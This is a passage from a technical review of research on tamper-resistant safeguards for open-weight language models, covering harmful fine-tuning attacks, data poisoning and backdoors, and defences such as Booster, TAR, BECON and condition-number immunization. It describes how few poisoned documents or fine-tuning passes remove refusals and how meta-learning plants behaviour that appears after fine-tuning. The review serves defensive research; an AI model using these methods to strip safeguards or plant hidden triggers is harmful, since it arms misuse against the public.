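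Some of this damage may come from unsuitable settings. When Hossain and colleagues trained a Llama model on CTRL's data mixture without applying the defence, its MMLU-Pro score collapsed in the same way. They also recognised that several of the defences, including Booster, were designed for weaker attackers, so they created a weakened attack with a short training run and a small share of harmful data. They searched for the settings that made Booster and a version of TAR most resistant to this attack, then searched again for the most effective attacks on the newly protected models.

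The tuned defences helped against the weakened attack. Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the harm to general ability in five of six cases. Against the full-strength attack, however, every version scored at least 0.82, tuned or not.

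These results can be reconciled with Booster's own paper, in which Huang and colleagues showed good protection when a company controls the training and few examples are harmful. The weakened attack resembles that situation. The defence may well be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning. It is much less useful to the developer of an open-weight model, because nobody can limit an attacker to a short training run or a small share of harmful data.

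Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller search on two larger models without special defences. The same kind of harmful fine-tuning gave scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. It gave 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 for the 8B version. A second kind of attack on the Qwen models gave almost equal scores (0.88 and 0.89). Size alone offers no protection up to 70 billion weights, but the experiment doesn't show whether the defences would work better in larger models.

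Other tests from 2026 found that defences built to resist fine-tuning often fail against methods that involve no training (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026; *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*; *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*).

### Why protection and capability need a joint score

A model can score low on harmfulness because it refuses or because it is too weak to give a useful answer. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model in TamperBench, with 0.6 billion weights, averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT, while the 8B version averaged 0.84. The two refused at nearly the same rate, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing, which lowered its score.

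A high harmfulness score can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting how much capability it could lose, its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but would probably have been little practical help to anyone. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in harmfulness correlated only moderately with changes in MMLU-Pro (−0.39), so a researcher cannot infer one from the other.

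TamperBench deals with this by limiting how much of its pre-tampering score a model can lose. An attack on TAR's released model therefore only had to preserve nine-tenths of a score that was already low. The limit stops an attacker from getting credit for a broken model, but it doesn't penalise a defence for breaking the model before release, so readers also have to check the starting score.

Dahlgren and Muhamed combine the two quantities in a single number. TamperTest takes the product of its safety score (wrong answers on hazardous biology) and its capability score (right answers on general tests) at each point t, and adds up the products over an attack of T steps:

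tamper resistance = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt.

In practice they estimate the total from their periodic measurements and report it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Multiplying safety by capability gives a low result when either is very low, even if their average is not. A model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1 has the same average as one with 0.5 for both, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25. Multiplying at each point in the attack also gives a different result from multiplying the averages over the whole attack. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. The product at every point is 0, which better describes a model that was never safe and useful at the same time.

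Measuring safety throughout the attack also distinguishes defences that end with the same result. If one model stays safe for 400 steps and another for 50, they may get the same score in a test run only at step 500, although breaking the first takes far more steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, which a single final measurement would also miss.

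By this measure, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini ranked first among the eleven models, with 0.358, although it had no special defence. TAR ranked last, with 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in the text. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's internal states during training, scored 0.321, just ahead of the undefended Llama 3.1 at 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, a gap that small means little, and the two underlying models also differ slightly.

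A model that guessed every answer on four-option tests would have a safety score of 0.75 and a capability score of 0.25, for a product of about 0.19. That is higher than TAR's score and nearly equal to the 0.194 of Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary working model. An undefended model that knows a lot of biology loses points for its knowledge even if an attack changes nothing. Judging what a defence adds therefore requires comparing the defended model with its undefended version, and looking at the separate curves for safety and capability as well as their product.

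## Do models that learn faster lose their safeguards faster?

Developers want adaptable models, which need little data and training to learn a new task. A model can learn to comply with harmful requests through the same training procedure as any other task. A model that needs fewer examples to learn tasks in general should therefore need fewer to learn harmful behaviour. If this hypothesis is right, safeguards will get weaker as models get better at learning, even if developers put the same effort into safety training.

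To test whether models that learn faster also lose their safeguards faster, researchers have to measure how fast each model learns harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Suppose a small model needs 1,000 examples to learn legal drafting and 200 to lose its refusals. If a larger model needs 500 and 100, both changes happen twice as fast, as the hypothesis predicts. If it needs 500 and 20, something besides faster learning has also made its refusals fragile, and a developer might be able to fix that without making the model learn more slowly.

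### Larger models and poisoned data

Most of the evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes, because larger language models are generally more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. Some of it comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone hides harmful examples in otherwise ordinary training data.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights. In their first experiment, 100 poisoned examples taught the models to judge any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. On kinds of task absent from training, the 3-billion model made this mistake more than twice as often as the 770-million one. The 11-billion model was not noticeably worse than the 3-billion one, which was already wrong nearly every time. Larger models also needed fewer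 passes through the data to reach the same error rate. Wan and colleagues linked this to sample efficiency, which researchers usually regard as an advantage.

In their second experiment, the poisoned examples were meant to spoil the model's answers on any task when the phrase appeared. Scores fell by an average of 36.9 points in the smallest model but only 25.0 in the largest, the opposite of the first result and of what the hypothesis predicts. Both experiments taught the models to make errors and did not remove a safeguard, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

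Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test that did include refusals. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful, so none contained more than 100 harmful examples. One kind of dataset taught models to comply with harmful requests, another to give politically slanted answers, and a third to write insecure code when a certain cue appeared in the prompt.

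The researchers scored every model before fine-tuning and after each of five passes through the data. For harmful requests they used the StrongREJECT score. They then fitted the equation

change in score = a + b + β log N,

where N is the number of weights, a is a constant for each model series and b is a constant for each poisoning rate. A positive β means that, within a series and at the same poisoning rate, larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour.

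| Behaviour | β after 1 pass | β after 2 passes | β after 5 passes | p-value after 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Giving politically slanted answers | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code on a cue | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the trend was significant for the first two behaviours but not for insecure code. If the logarithm is natural, a β of 0.063 means a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. That effect is noticeable but small compared with the difference between a model that refuses and one that complies fully.

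Gemma 2 was an exception, because its larger versions learned less harmful behaviour than its smaller ones. Even after correcting for having singled out this series after seeing its results, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a reversed trend at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for slanted answers. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may be responsible. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend was significant for all three behaviours after every pass except the first for insecure code. The exception shows that how a developer trains a model can outweigh the effect of its size.

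The results also leave some doubt about whether the larger models learned faster. If speed were the only difference, the smaller models should have begun to catch up, and β should have fallen. For harmful requests, β hardly changed between the second pass and the fifth, although five passes may be too few for smaller models to catch up. The larger models may also have given better harmful answers, which would have raised their StrongREJECT scores too.

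Bowen and colleagues give sample efficiency and easily removed safety training as possible explanations for the trend with size. They propose testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. They did not run this test, which would be a larger-scale version of the comparison between legal drafting and refusals.

A single model can learn harmful and harmless things at different speeds. Wan and colleagues tracked both kinds of learning in their 3-billion-parameter model. After two passes through the data, its accuracy on ordinary tasks was only 4.5 points below its level after ten. The poisoned examples succeeded 21.4% of the time after two passes, compared with 92.8% after ten. The model therefore learned the ordinary tasks much earlier than the planted error, probably because the poisoned examples conflicted with the rest of the data.

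### What later studies add on size

Later studies have not clearly confirmed the trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tabulates published findings on how risks change with model size. Under poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, the table lists only one study that reported a trend, by Bowen and colleagues, and four that found safeguards fragile but reported no effect of size. The table is incomplete, since it omits Wan and colleagues, but it suggests that replications are scarce.

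However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to a similar degree. It pretrained the models from scratch on data in proportion to their size, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The paper reports the same pattern for fine-tuning.

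The largest models needed about as many poisoned documents as the smallest, but those documents made up a far smaller share of their training data, so whether this counts as a trend depends on which measure one uses. A simple version of the hypothesis predicts that larger models would need fewer documents. However, the larger models also trained on more clean text, which counteracts the poison and may have cancelled out the effect of their greater sample efficiency.

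For deliberate attacks on finished models, TamperBench found that size gave no protection up to 70 billion weights.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Safeguards might also be fragile because they are a small, late addition to what a model has learned. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it acquired in pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the weaker spring, which represents the small set of safety data, stretches more.

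Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses text, since a model that predicts the next word well can also store the text in less space. Let γ₁ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining data and γ₂ how badly it compresses the safety data. If l is the amount of new fine-tuning data relative to the safety data, then for small l

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the safety data, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If a developer used 10,000 times as much data for pretraining as for safety training, the model's fit to the safety data should deteriorate roughly 10,000 times as fast.

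The proof assumes that the model learned all the data together, but in practice fine-tuning comes after the rest of training. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues describe as the main limitation of the theory. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a model might lose its safety training first than for predicting how fast it will lose it.

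In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each one at successive stages. They then trained the earlier version to imitate the later one's answers, and the later version to imitate the earlier one's. Training the later version to imitate the earlier one produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case), and some of it might come from differences between the texts that the two versions wrote. Still, it was always in the direction the theory predicts.

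Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. This suggests that simply adding more of the same safety data may not strengthen a safeguard.

Ji and colleagues then varied size and pretraining separately. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost their safety training faster at first and more slowly afterwards. More pretraining had the same effect in versions of a single small model, TinyLlama, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion words or word fragments. The researchers leave open how strongly elasticity depends on size, and three models and three stages of pretraining are too few to establish a law.

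Model size stayed the same in the TinyLlama experiment, so something other than the number of weights must have made the safety training less durable. But the result does not show whether the model was reverting to its earlier behavior or learning faster. The fine-tuning data was unsafe, so a model that had only become a faster learner would also have become unsafe quickly. Fine-tuning the same versions on an unrelated harmless task, and measuring how fast they learned it, would help distinguish the two explanations.

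If sample efficiency causes the loss of safeguards, anything that makes a model learn faster will make its safeguards easier to remove. If the cause is drift, the balance between pretraining and safety training matters more, and a model that learns quickly but has a different balance might keep its safeguards for longer.

### Easier to strip, or more dangerous once stripped

A larger model may be a greater danger without its safeguards even if they are no easier to remove. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this second kind of danger in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They estimated what a model could contribute to serious harm by

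effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × rate of compliance with dangerous requests.

They calculated this before and after removing the safeguards, and called the difference the safety gap.

With safeguards in place, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, although the 70-billion-parameter version complied with more. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed the models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capabilities would be about 0.52 and 0.81, and the difference would come entirely from their knowledge.

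The safety gap widened with size in both families. But the study cannot show that larger models lose their safeguards faster, because it compared models before and after a fixed procedure and did not record how many examples each one needed. Fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples removed safeguards at every size, so the result is weak evidence about which models would have lost them first.

Fine-tuning away the safeguards also lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but larger models generally lost less. An attacker who removes a large model's safeguards therefore starts with a more knowledgeable model and usually loses less of its quality.

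These results suggest caution about the trend Bowen and colleagues found, because their score also rises with the quality of the answers. The fast-learning hypothesis concerns only how quickly a model becomes willing to comply. Researchers could test it by counting refusals after each small batch of harmful examples and grading answer quality separately.

Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant across model sizes while the safeguards were in place. A developer who tests only the intact models could conclude that a larger model is no more dangerous than a smaller one. The researchers studied only two model families, both with ordinary safety training, so their results do not show how the gap would change with size in models with tamper-resistant safeguards.

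### Testing adaptability itself

A model's size is a poor stand-in for its adaptability because many other things vary with size. Developers may give models of different sizes different data, distil the small ones from the large ones, or put more work into the safety of their flagship model. Safety can vary with size even before anyone tampers with a model. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time in the version with 1 billion weights, 8.6% with 4 billion, 15.6% with 12 billion and 14.5% with 27 billion. The larger versions often began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful answer anyway. If fine-tuning made the larger versions comply sooner, the reason might be that their safeguards were weaker from the start.

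A better experiment would start with two copies of one model and meta-train only one of them to learn quickly. The researchers would give both copies the same safety training and check that they were equally capable and likely to refuse. They could then count the examples each copy needed to learn harmless tasks and to stop refusing. None of the studies described so far did this, and the closest experiments used small image classifiers with no safeguards.

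Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, trained classifiers with MAML and other methods, then tested whether an adversary could mislead them as they learned a new task. Each task supplied 25 photographs, five from each of five classes. The adversary could alter a few of these so slightly that a person would not notice. The researchers then tested the classifier on unaltered photographs. The table shows the accuracy of MAML classifiers that learned the task in one step or in ten.

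| Altered photographs | Accuracy after one step (%) | Accuracy after ten steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.5 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 22.8 |

Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. With ten altered photographs, the meta-trained classifiers did worse than ones that started from random weights and learned from unaltered photographs, so the adversary had removed the benefit of meta-learning. The attack reduced accuracy more for one-step learners than for ten-step learners, which fits the idea that fast learning makes a model easier to mislead. But on a simpler set of handwritten characters, the two kinds of learner had nearly the same accuracy, 61.4% and 62.4%, when the adversary altered ten images.

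This is the closest thing to a direct test, but it only partly resembles the loss of a safeguard. The classifiers were learning a new task incorrectly from corrupted examples, so they had no earlier behaviour to lose. The comparison also varied the number of learning steps, not how well the starting weights suited fast learning.

Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, studied the loss of earlier behaviour more directly, and their results count against the hypothesis. They trained image classifiers with a first-order relative of MAML and planted a backdoor that made them mistake certain marked images for another class. The question was whether a model trained to adapt quickly would soon lose this behaviour when it learned from harmless examples.

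The model kept most of the planted behaviour after harmless training. On handwritten characters, the planted error initially affected 78% of the marked images used to plant it, and still affected about half after 50 more rounds of training. On photographs, the rate fell only from 74% to 68% after 100 rounds. Fine-tuning for ten times as long as usual also failed to remove the behaviour, even when the data included correctly labelled images from the affected classes. But these images lacked the mark, so the harmless training never directly contradicted what the model had learned about marked images. Harmful fine-tuning does contradict a refusal safeguard, because it shows the model compliant answers to requests it would refuse.

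Learning faster does not always mean forgetting more. *Is Fast Adaptation All You Need?* (2019) notes that researchers had already used meta-learning to reduce forgetting in models that learn one task after another, and raises the possibility that training for fast adaptation is enough to produce this benefit. In principle, a model could learn a new task quickly by making only a few changes, which would leave most of its earlier training intact. That would protect a safeguard against the side effects of harmless fine-tuning, but not against an attacker who trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

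Fast learning may also make safeguards easier to install. In a pilot study of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Canale estimated how the compute needed to correct an undesirable behaviour grows with the number of weights, N. For risky stated dispositions, the compute grew in proportion to N^0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much. For false answers, it hardly changed with size. The compute needed to train on one example normally rises roughly in proportion to N, which implies that the larger models needed fewer examples to correct. The results for sycophancy were inconclusive. A planted hidden behaviour was easy to remove when the trainer knew what triggered it, but it remained after ordinary safety training at four of the five sizes. If this pattern holds more widely, a developer can install a safeguard in a fast learner with little training, but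 an attacker can also remove it with little training.

The question is more pressing for systems that update their own weights during use, because they would in effect be continually fine-tuned, partly on data from their users. Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments, so these updates might also weaken a safeguard without anyone intending it. A company running such a system could not rely on a safety test from the day of release, even if it kept the weights private. None of the experiments described above tested such a system, so the evidence for this concern comes from models that people fine-tuned in separate sessions.

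### Why an attack can be less reliable than a defence

Meta-learning can be used for harm as well as protection. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used it to prepare models whose harmful behaviour appears only after someone fine-tunes them for an ordinary purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the main limitation of meta-learned defences as their brittleness when later fine-tuning varies. This brittleness matters much less for an attack, because an attack that works in only some runs is still a serious threat.

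Suppose a defence holds in 99% of fine-tuning runs, and the runs are independent. Over 100 runs, the chance that it never fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It will probably fail at least once, and for an open-weight model one failure may be enough to defeat the defence. Now suppose that a harmful behaviour planted in advance appears in 20% of runs. If 1,000 people fine-tune the model, about 200 will end up with a harmful version, so the attacker has largely succeeded.

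Variation between runs is also common without any special attack or defence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 versions of two models after fine-tuning on general-purpose data. Measured safety changed, often substantially, with the model, dataset and length of training. A defender has to anticipate all of this variation before releasing the weights.

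## Making harmful tasks slow to learn and harmless ones fast

How fast a model learns depends on the task, because the same weights can be a good starting point for one task and a bad one for another. A developer might therefore be able to release a model that learns harmless tasks quickly and harmful ones slowly. That model would resist attackers and still meet the trainability condition. Several groups have used the mathematics of gradient descent to work out when this is possible.

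### Curvature and the condition number

In a model with many weights, the loss can curve sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another, like a valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest:

κ = σ_max / σ_min.

When κ is 1, the valley is a round bowl and gradient descent moves straight toward the bottom. When κ is high, steps must be short, because longer ones overshoot in the steep direction and raise the loss. These short steps make little progress along the valley floor.

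The loss ½(x² + 0.01y²), with weights x and y, has curvature 1 in the x direction and 0.01 in the y direction, so κ is 100. The gradient is (x, 0.01y). With a step size of 1, the first step takes x to 0 but only multiplies y by 0.99, so y takes about 69 steps to halve. Longer steps don't help much, because with any step size above 2, x moves further from 0 at every step.

For bowl-shaped losses in general, gradient descent with a suitable step size obeys

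‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²,

where w_t stands for the weights after t steps and w* for the best weights. With κ at 100, this guarantees only that the squared distance to the solution shrinks by 1% per step.

### A definition of an immunized model

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, built a defence on this inequality. They analysed a simple case in which the released model multiplies each input by a matrix θ to produce a list of features. The attacker leaves θ alone and uses gradient descent to train a new linear layer on top of the features, with squared error as the loss. The curvatures of the attacker's loss are the singular values of the matrix

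H(θ) = θᵀKθ,

where K records how much the attacker's inputs vary in each direction. Write κ_harm(θ) for the condition number of the harmful task and κ_orig(θ) for that of the model's original task, and let I stand for using the raw inputs with no feature extractor. An immunized model has to satisfy

κ_harm(θ) ≫ κ_harm(I) and κ_orig(θ) ≤ κ_orig(I),

and it must still do the original task about as well as an ordinary model. These requirements correspond roughly to resistance, trainability and stability. However, the trainability requirement covers only the original task, whereas users of an open-weight model will want to teach it many others.

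An example with two input features shows how one matrix can satisfy both inequalities. Suppose the original task's inputs have variances of 10 and 1 along the two features, and the harmful task's inputs have variances of 1 and 10. Both condition numbers are 10. If θ shrinks the first feature's variance to a tenth, the original task's variances become 1 and 1, and its condition number drops to 1. The harmful task's variances become 0.1 and 10, and its condition number rises to 100. If the two tasks had identical variances, any change to θ would affect both condition numbers equally. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the strength of immunization depends on the angles between the main directions in which the two datasets vary.

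The formula for H(θ) does not include the answers the attacker wants the model to learn. In this setting, two tasks with the same inputs but different answers therefore always have the same condition number, so a developer cannot slow one without slowing the other. This is a problem for a refusal safeguard, because the harmful and safe behaviours are different answers to the same request.

To find a suitable θ, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the ordinary training loss. For a matrix with singular values σᵢ, they are

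R_well = ½(σ_max² − average of σᵢ²),

R_ill = 2 / (average of σᵢ² − σ_min²).

The program applies R_well, a penalty from earlier work, to the original task. R_well is zero when all the curvatures are equal, so minimising it makes the valley rounder. The program applies R_ill to the harmful task, and this penalty shrinks as the lowest curvature falls further below the average. Zheng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step on R_well lowers the condition number of the original task, and that a sufficiently small step on R_ill raises the condition number of the harmful task, provided the largest or smallest curvature is unique. These guarantees cover each penalty separately, but the program minimises both penalties and the training loss at once, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold for the combination.

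In the first experiment, the original task was to predict the lot size of houses and the "harmful" one was to predict the sale price, using houses from different zones. The table shows how much each method multiplied the condition number for each task. The last column divides the harmful task's figure by the original task's, so a high value means the method slowed the harmful task selectively.

| Method | Harmful task | Original task | Ratio |
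|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Direct optimisation of both condition numbers | 1.5 | 0.016 | 93 |
| Both penalties | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 |

IMMA is an earlier meta-learned defence by two of the same researchers. In this comparison, it slowed learning on both tasks, while the two penalties slowed the harmful one and sped up the harmless one. Zheng and colleagues also tested all 90 ordered pairs of tasks formed from the ten handwritten digits. Their method succeeded for every pair and IMMA for only one.

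They then immunized two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, against recognising car models or guessing the country where a photograph was taken. The theory no longer applies to these networks, and the attacker still trained only a final linear layer. The harmful task's condition number rose 2.4-fold and 3.3-fold in ResNet18, and 7.9-fold and 20.9-fold in the transformer, while the original task's condition number fell in all four cases. ResNet18 lost three to six points of accuracy on its original task, and the transformer gained slightly.

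These increases are small for a security measure. Gradient descent's training time in the slowest direction grows roughly in proportion to κ, so a 2.4-fold increase in κ makes that part of training about 2.4 times as long. Casper and colleagues cautioned that even a hundredfold increase in steps might barely hinder an attacker.

### Why the gradient must be small as well

An attack can be fast even when progress in one direction is slow. In the two-weight example, suppose the attacker starts from x = y = 1, where the loss is 0.505. After one step, x is 0, y is 0.99 and the loss is about 0.005. That step removes 99% of the loss, even though κ is 100, because almost all of the loss lay in the steep direction.

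Suppose the attacker starts from x = 0 and y = 10 instead. The loss is 0.5, nearly the same as before, and κ is still 100, but the gradient's length is only 0.1 instead of about 1. One step lowers the loss to 0.49, and halving the initial loss takes about 35 steps. This starting point is on a plateau, where the loss is high but nearly flat.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, turn this observation into a criticism of the earlier theory. The inequality that Zheng and colleagues relied on is an upper limit on the attacker's remaining error. A high κ makes the limit looser, but an attacker may do far better than the limit. A defender needs a lower limit, which Nguyen and colleagues derive. For κ above 2 and a wide range of step sizes, it has the form

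L(θ_t) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ (L(θ₀) − L*) − cG_t.

Here L* is the lowest possible harmful loss, c is a positive number that depends on the step size and the curvature, and G_t is a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths along the attacker's path. To keep the right-hand side high, the defender needs a high κ and small gradients. Starting from x = y = 1, the right-hand side after one step is about −0.5, which is too low to guarantee anything. Starting from x = 0 and y = 10, it is 0.475, close to the true loss of 0.490.

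A small gradient might also mean that the model has nearly learned the harmful task, a possibility that arose with Booster. Nguyen and colleagues answer with a pair of limits that hold for bowl-shaped losses. If g is the gradient,

‖g‖² / (2σ_max) ≤ L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖g‖² / (2σ_min).

In the example, when the gradient has length 0.1, the loss can be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5. If κ were 1, the two limits would coincide, and a small gradient would always mean a small remaining loss. A high plateau therefore requires a high condition number, which is a good reason to combine the two.

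### BECON and its tests

The defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, BECON, minimises

L_refuse + λ₁L_plateau + λ₂ minₖ‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ maxₖ‖gₖ‖².

L_refuse is the same refusal loss that Booster uses. L_plateau is nearly the same as Booster's extra term but gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most in the simulated step. TAR was also designed to keep the attacker's loss flat and high, but over a whole simulated attack rather than a single step.

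The last two terms are a proxy for the condition number, which takes too much computation to calculate for a language model. The program splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the average gradient gₖ of each. Under a common approximation, the squared lengths of these gradients put a lower limit on the largest curvature and an upper limit on the smallest. Lengthening the longest gradient and shortening the shortest should therefore raise κ. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that κ rose during training, but only in one component of a small model. The last term also conflicts somewhat with the plateau term, since it rewards a large gradient while the plateau term favours small ones.

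The first test of BECON simulated a company fine-tuning a model on a customer's 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. When the harmless examples were grade-school maths, fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's share of unsafe answers to 23.9% if the model had been given ordinary safety training, 9.1% with Booster and 3.7% with BECON. BECON had the lowest share in eight of nine combinations of model and task. A direct adaptation of the method by Zheng and colleagues gave no protection on Llama-2-7B.

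The separate contributions of BECON's terms are less clear than the theory suggests. In the Llama-2-7B maths test, the full method did much better than either the curvature terms alone, which left 20.1% of answers unsafe, or the plateau term alone, which left 10.4%. But the curvature terms did far more in the other eleven pairings of model and task in a wider comparison, where they achieved at least 70% of the full method's reduction without the plateau term. They may work partly by flattening the loss, because one of them directly shrinks a gradient.

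For open weights, the attacker used only harmful data and could train for as long as they liked. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were unsafe after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Unsafe answers (%) | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
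| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON and Booster delayed the attack considerably, but by 100 passes all four defences had failed to about the same degree. BECON's advantage over Booster also disappeared in this test, so the extra curvature terms seem to add little against a persistent attacker. Most of these figures come from a single run. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-pass attack three times, RepNoise averaged 32.3% and BECON 25.6%, which reverses their order in the table. The paper describes BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

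The lower limit helps to explain this. It requires small gradients at every step of the attack, but BECON's training controls them only near the released weights. An attacker who keeps updating the weights will eventually leave the region where gradients are small.

Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON's terms to a knowledge restriction. Three passes of fine-tuning on the forget set raised an ordinary restricted model's score on WMDP's biology questions from about 26% to 51%, but left the BECON version at about 26%. In a test with 60 examples from the forget set, the ordinary model's score rose to 63% and the BECON version's to 36%. Both attacks were small.

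The trainability results are fairly good. After harmless fine-tuning, the BECON model reached 93.5% on judging the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 93.9% for an unprotected model. It scored 88.5% against 84.1% on sorting news articles, and 16.0% against 18.2% on grade-school maths. Protection also lowered scores by four to five points on two of four general tests. As with SEAM, the fine-tuning results are final accuracies, while the theory is about learning speeds, and none of the three tasks is similar to the harmful data.

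### When harmless training competes with a safeguard

A well-meaning user may want to improve a model at one task while keeping its refusals. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) study two ways of doing this in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. Their theorems apply to someone trying to preserve safety, so the results set no limit on what an attacker can do.

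In the first approach, the user adds safety examples to the training data and weights the loss on them by λ. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the user relies on a substitute. Chen and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference between the model's loss on the original safety data and the lowest possible loss. They prove an upper bound on the gap that shrinks as λ grows and as the substitute's prompts and answers become more similar to the original's, but a large λ cannot make up for a poor substitute.

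Greater weight on safety can reduce capability. If the capability gap is the corresponding difference for the new task, then

capability gap ≤ λ Σₓ D(x) · KL(safe answers to x, task answers to x).

The sum runs over the prompts x that occur in both datasets, D(x) is the frequency of x in the safety data, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the datasets have no prompts in common, the sum is zero and the safety examples have no downside for the user. If they share prompts but pair them with different answers, the limit rises with λ.

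This is a precise version of the idea that overlap between tasks causes the conflict, but the proof relies on the strong assumption that a model can learn any combination of answers, as if it treated each prompt separately. Real models generalise from one prompt to another, as the ten-example attacks of 2023 showed.

The second approach keeps the fine-tuned weights within a distance ε of the aligned model. The safety gap can then grow by at most L_s × ε, where L_s is the fastest rate at which the safety loss can change in that neighbourhood. If a developer makes the safety loss less sensitive to changes in the weights, users can safely fine-tune further from the aligned model. The possible gain in capability depends on how steep the new task's loss is at the aligned model.

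Experiments with Llama-2-7B agreed with the theorems. Fine-tuning on computer code, which had little overlap with the alignment data, gave a better trade-off than fine-tuning on general instructions. Keeping the weights close to their starting values preserved alignment but allowed less improvement. However, the alignment data consisted of general summarising and reasoning tasks, not refusals, so the experiments tested the mathematics more than safety.

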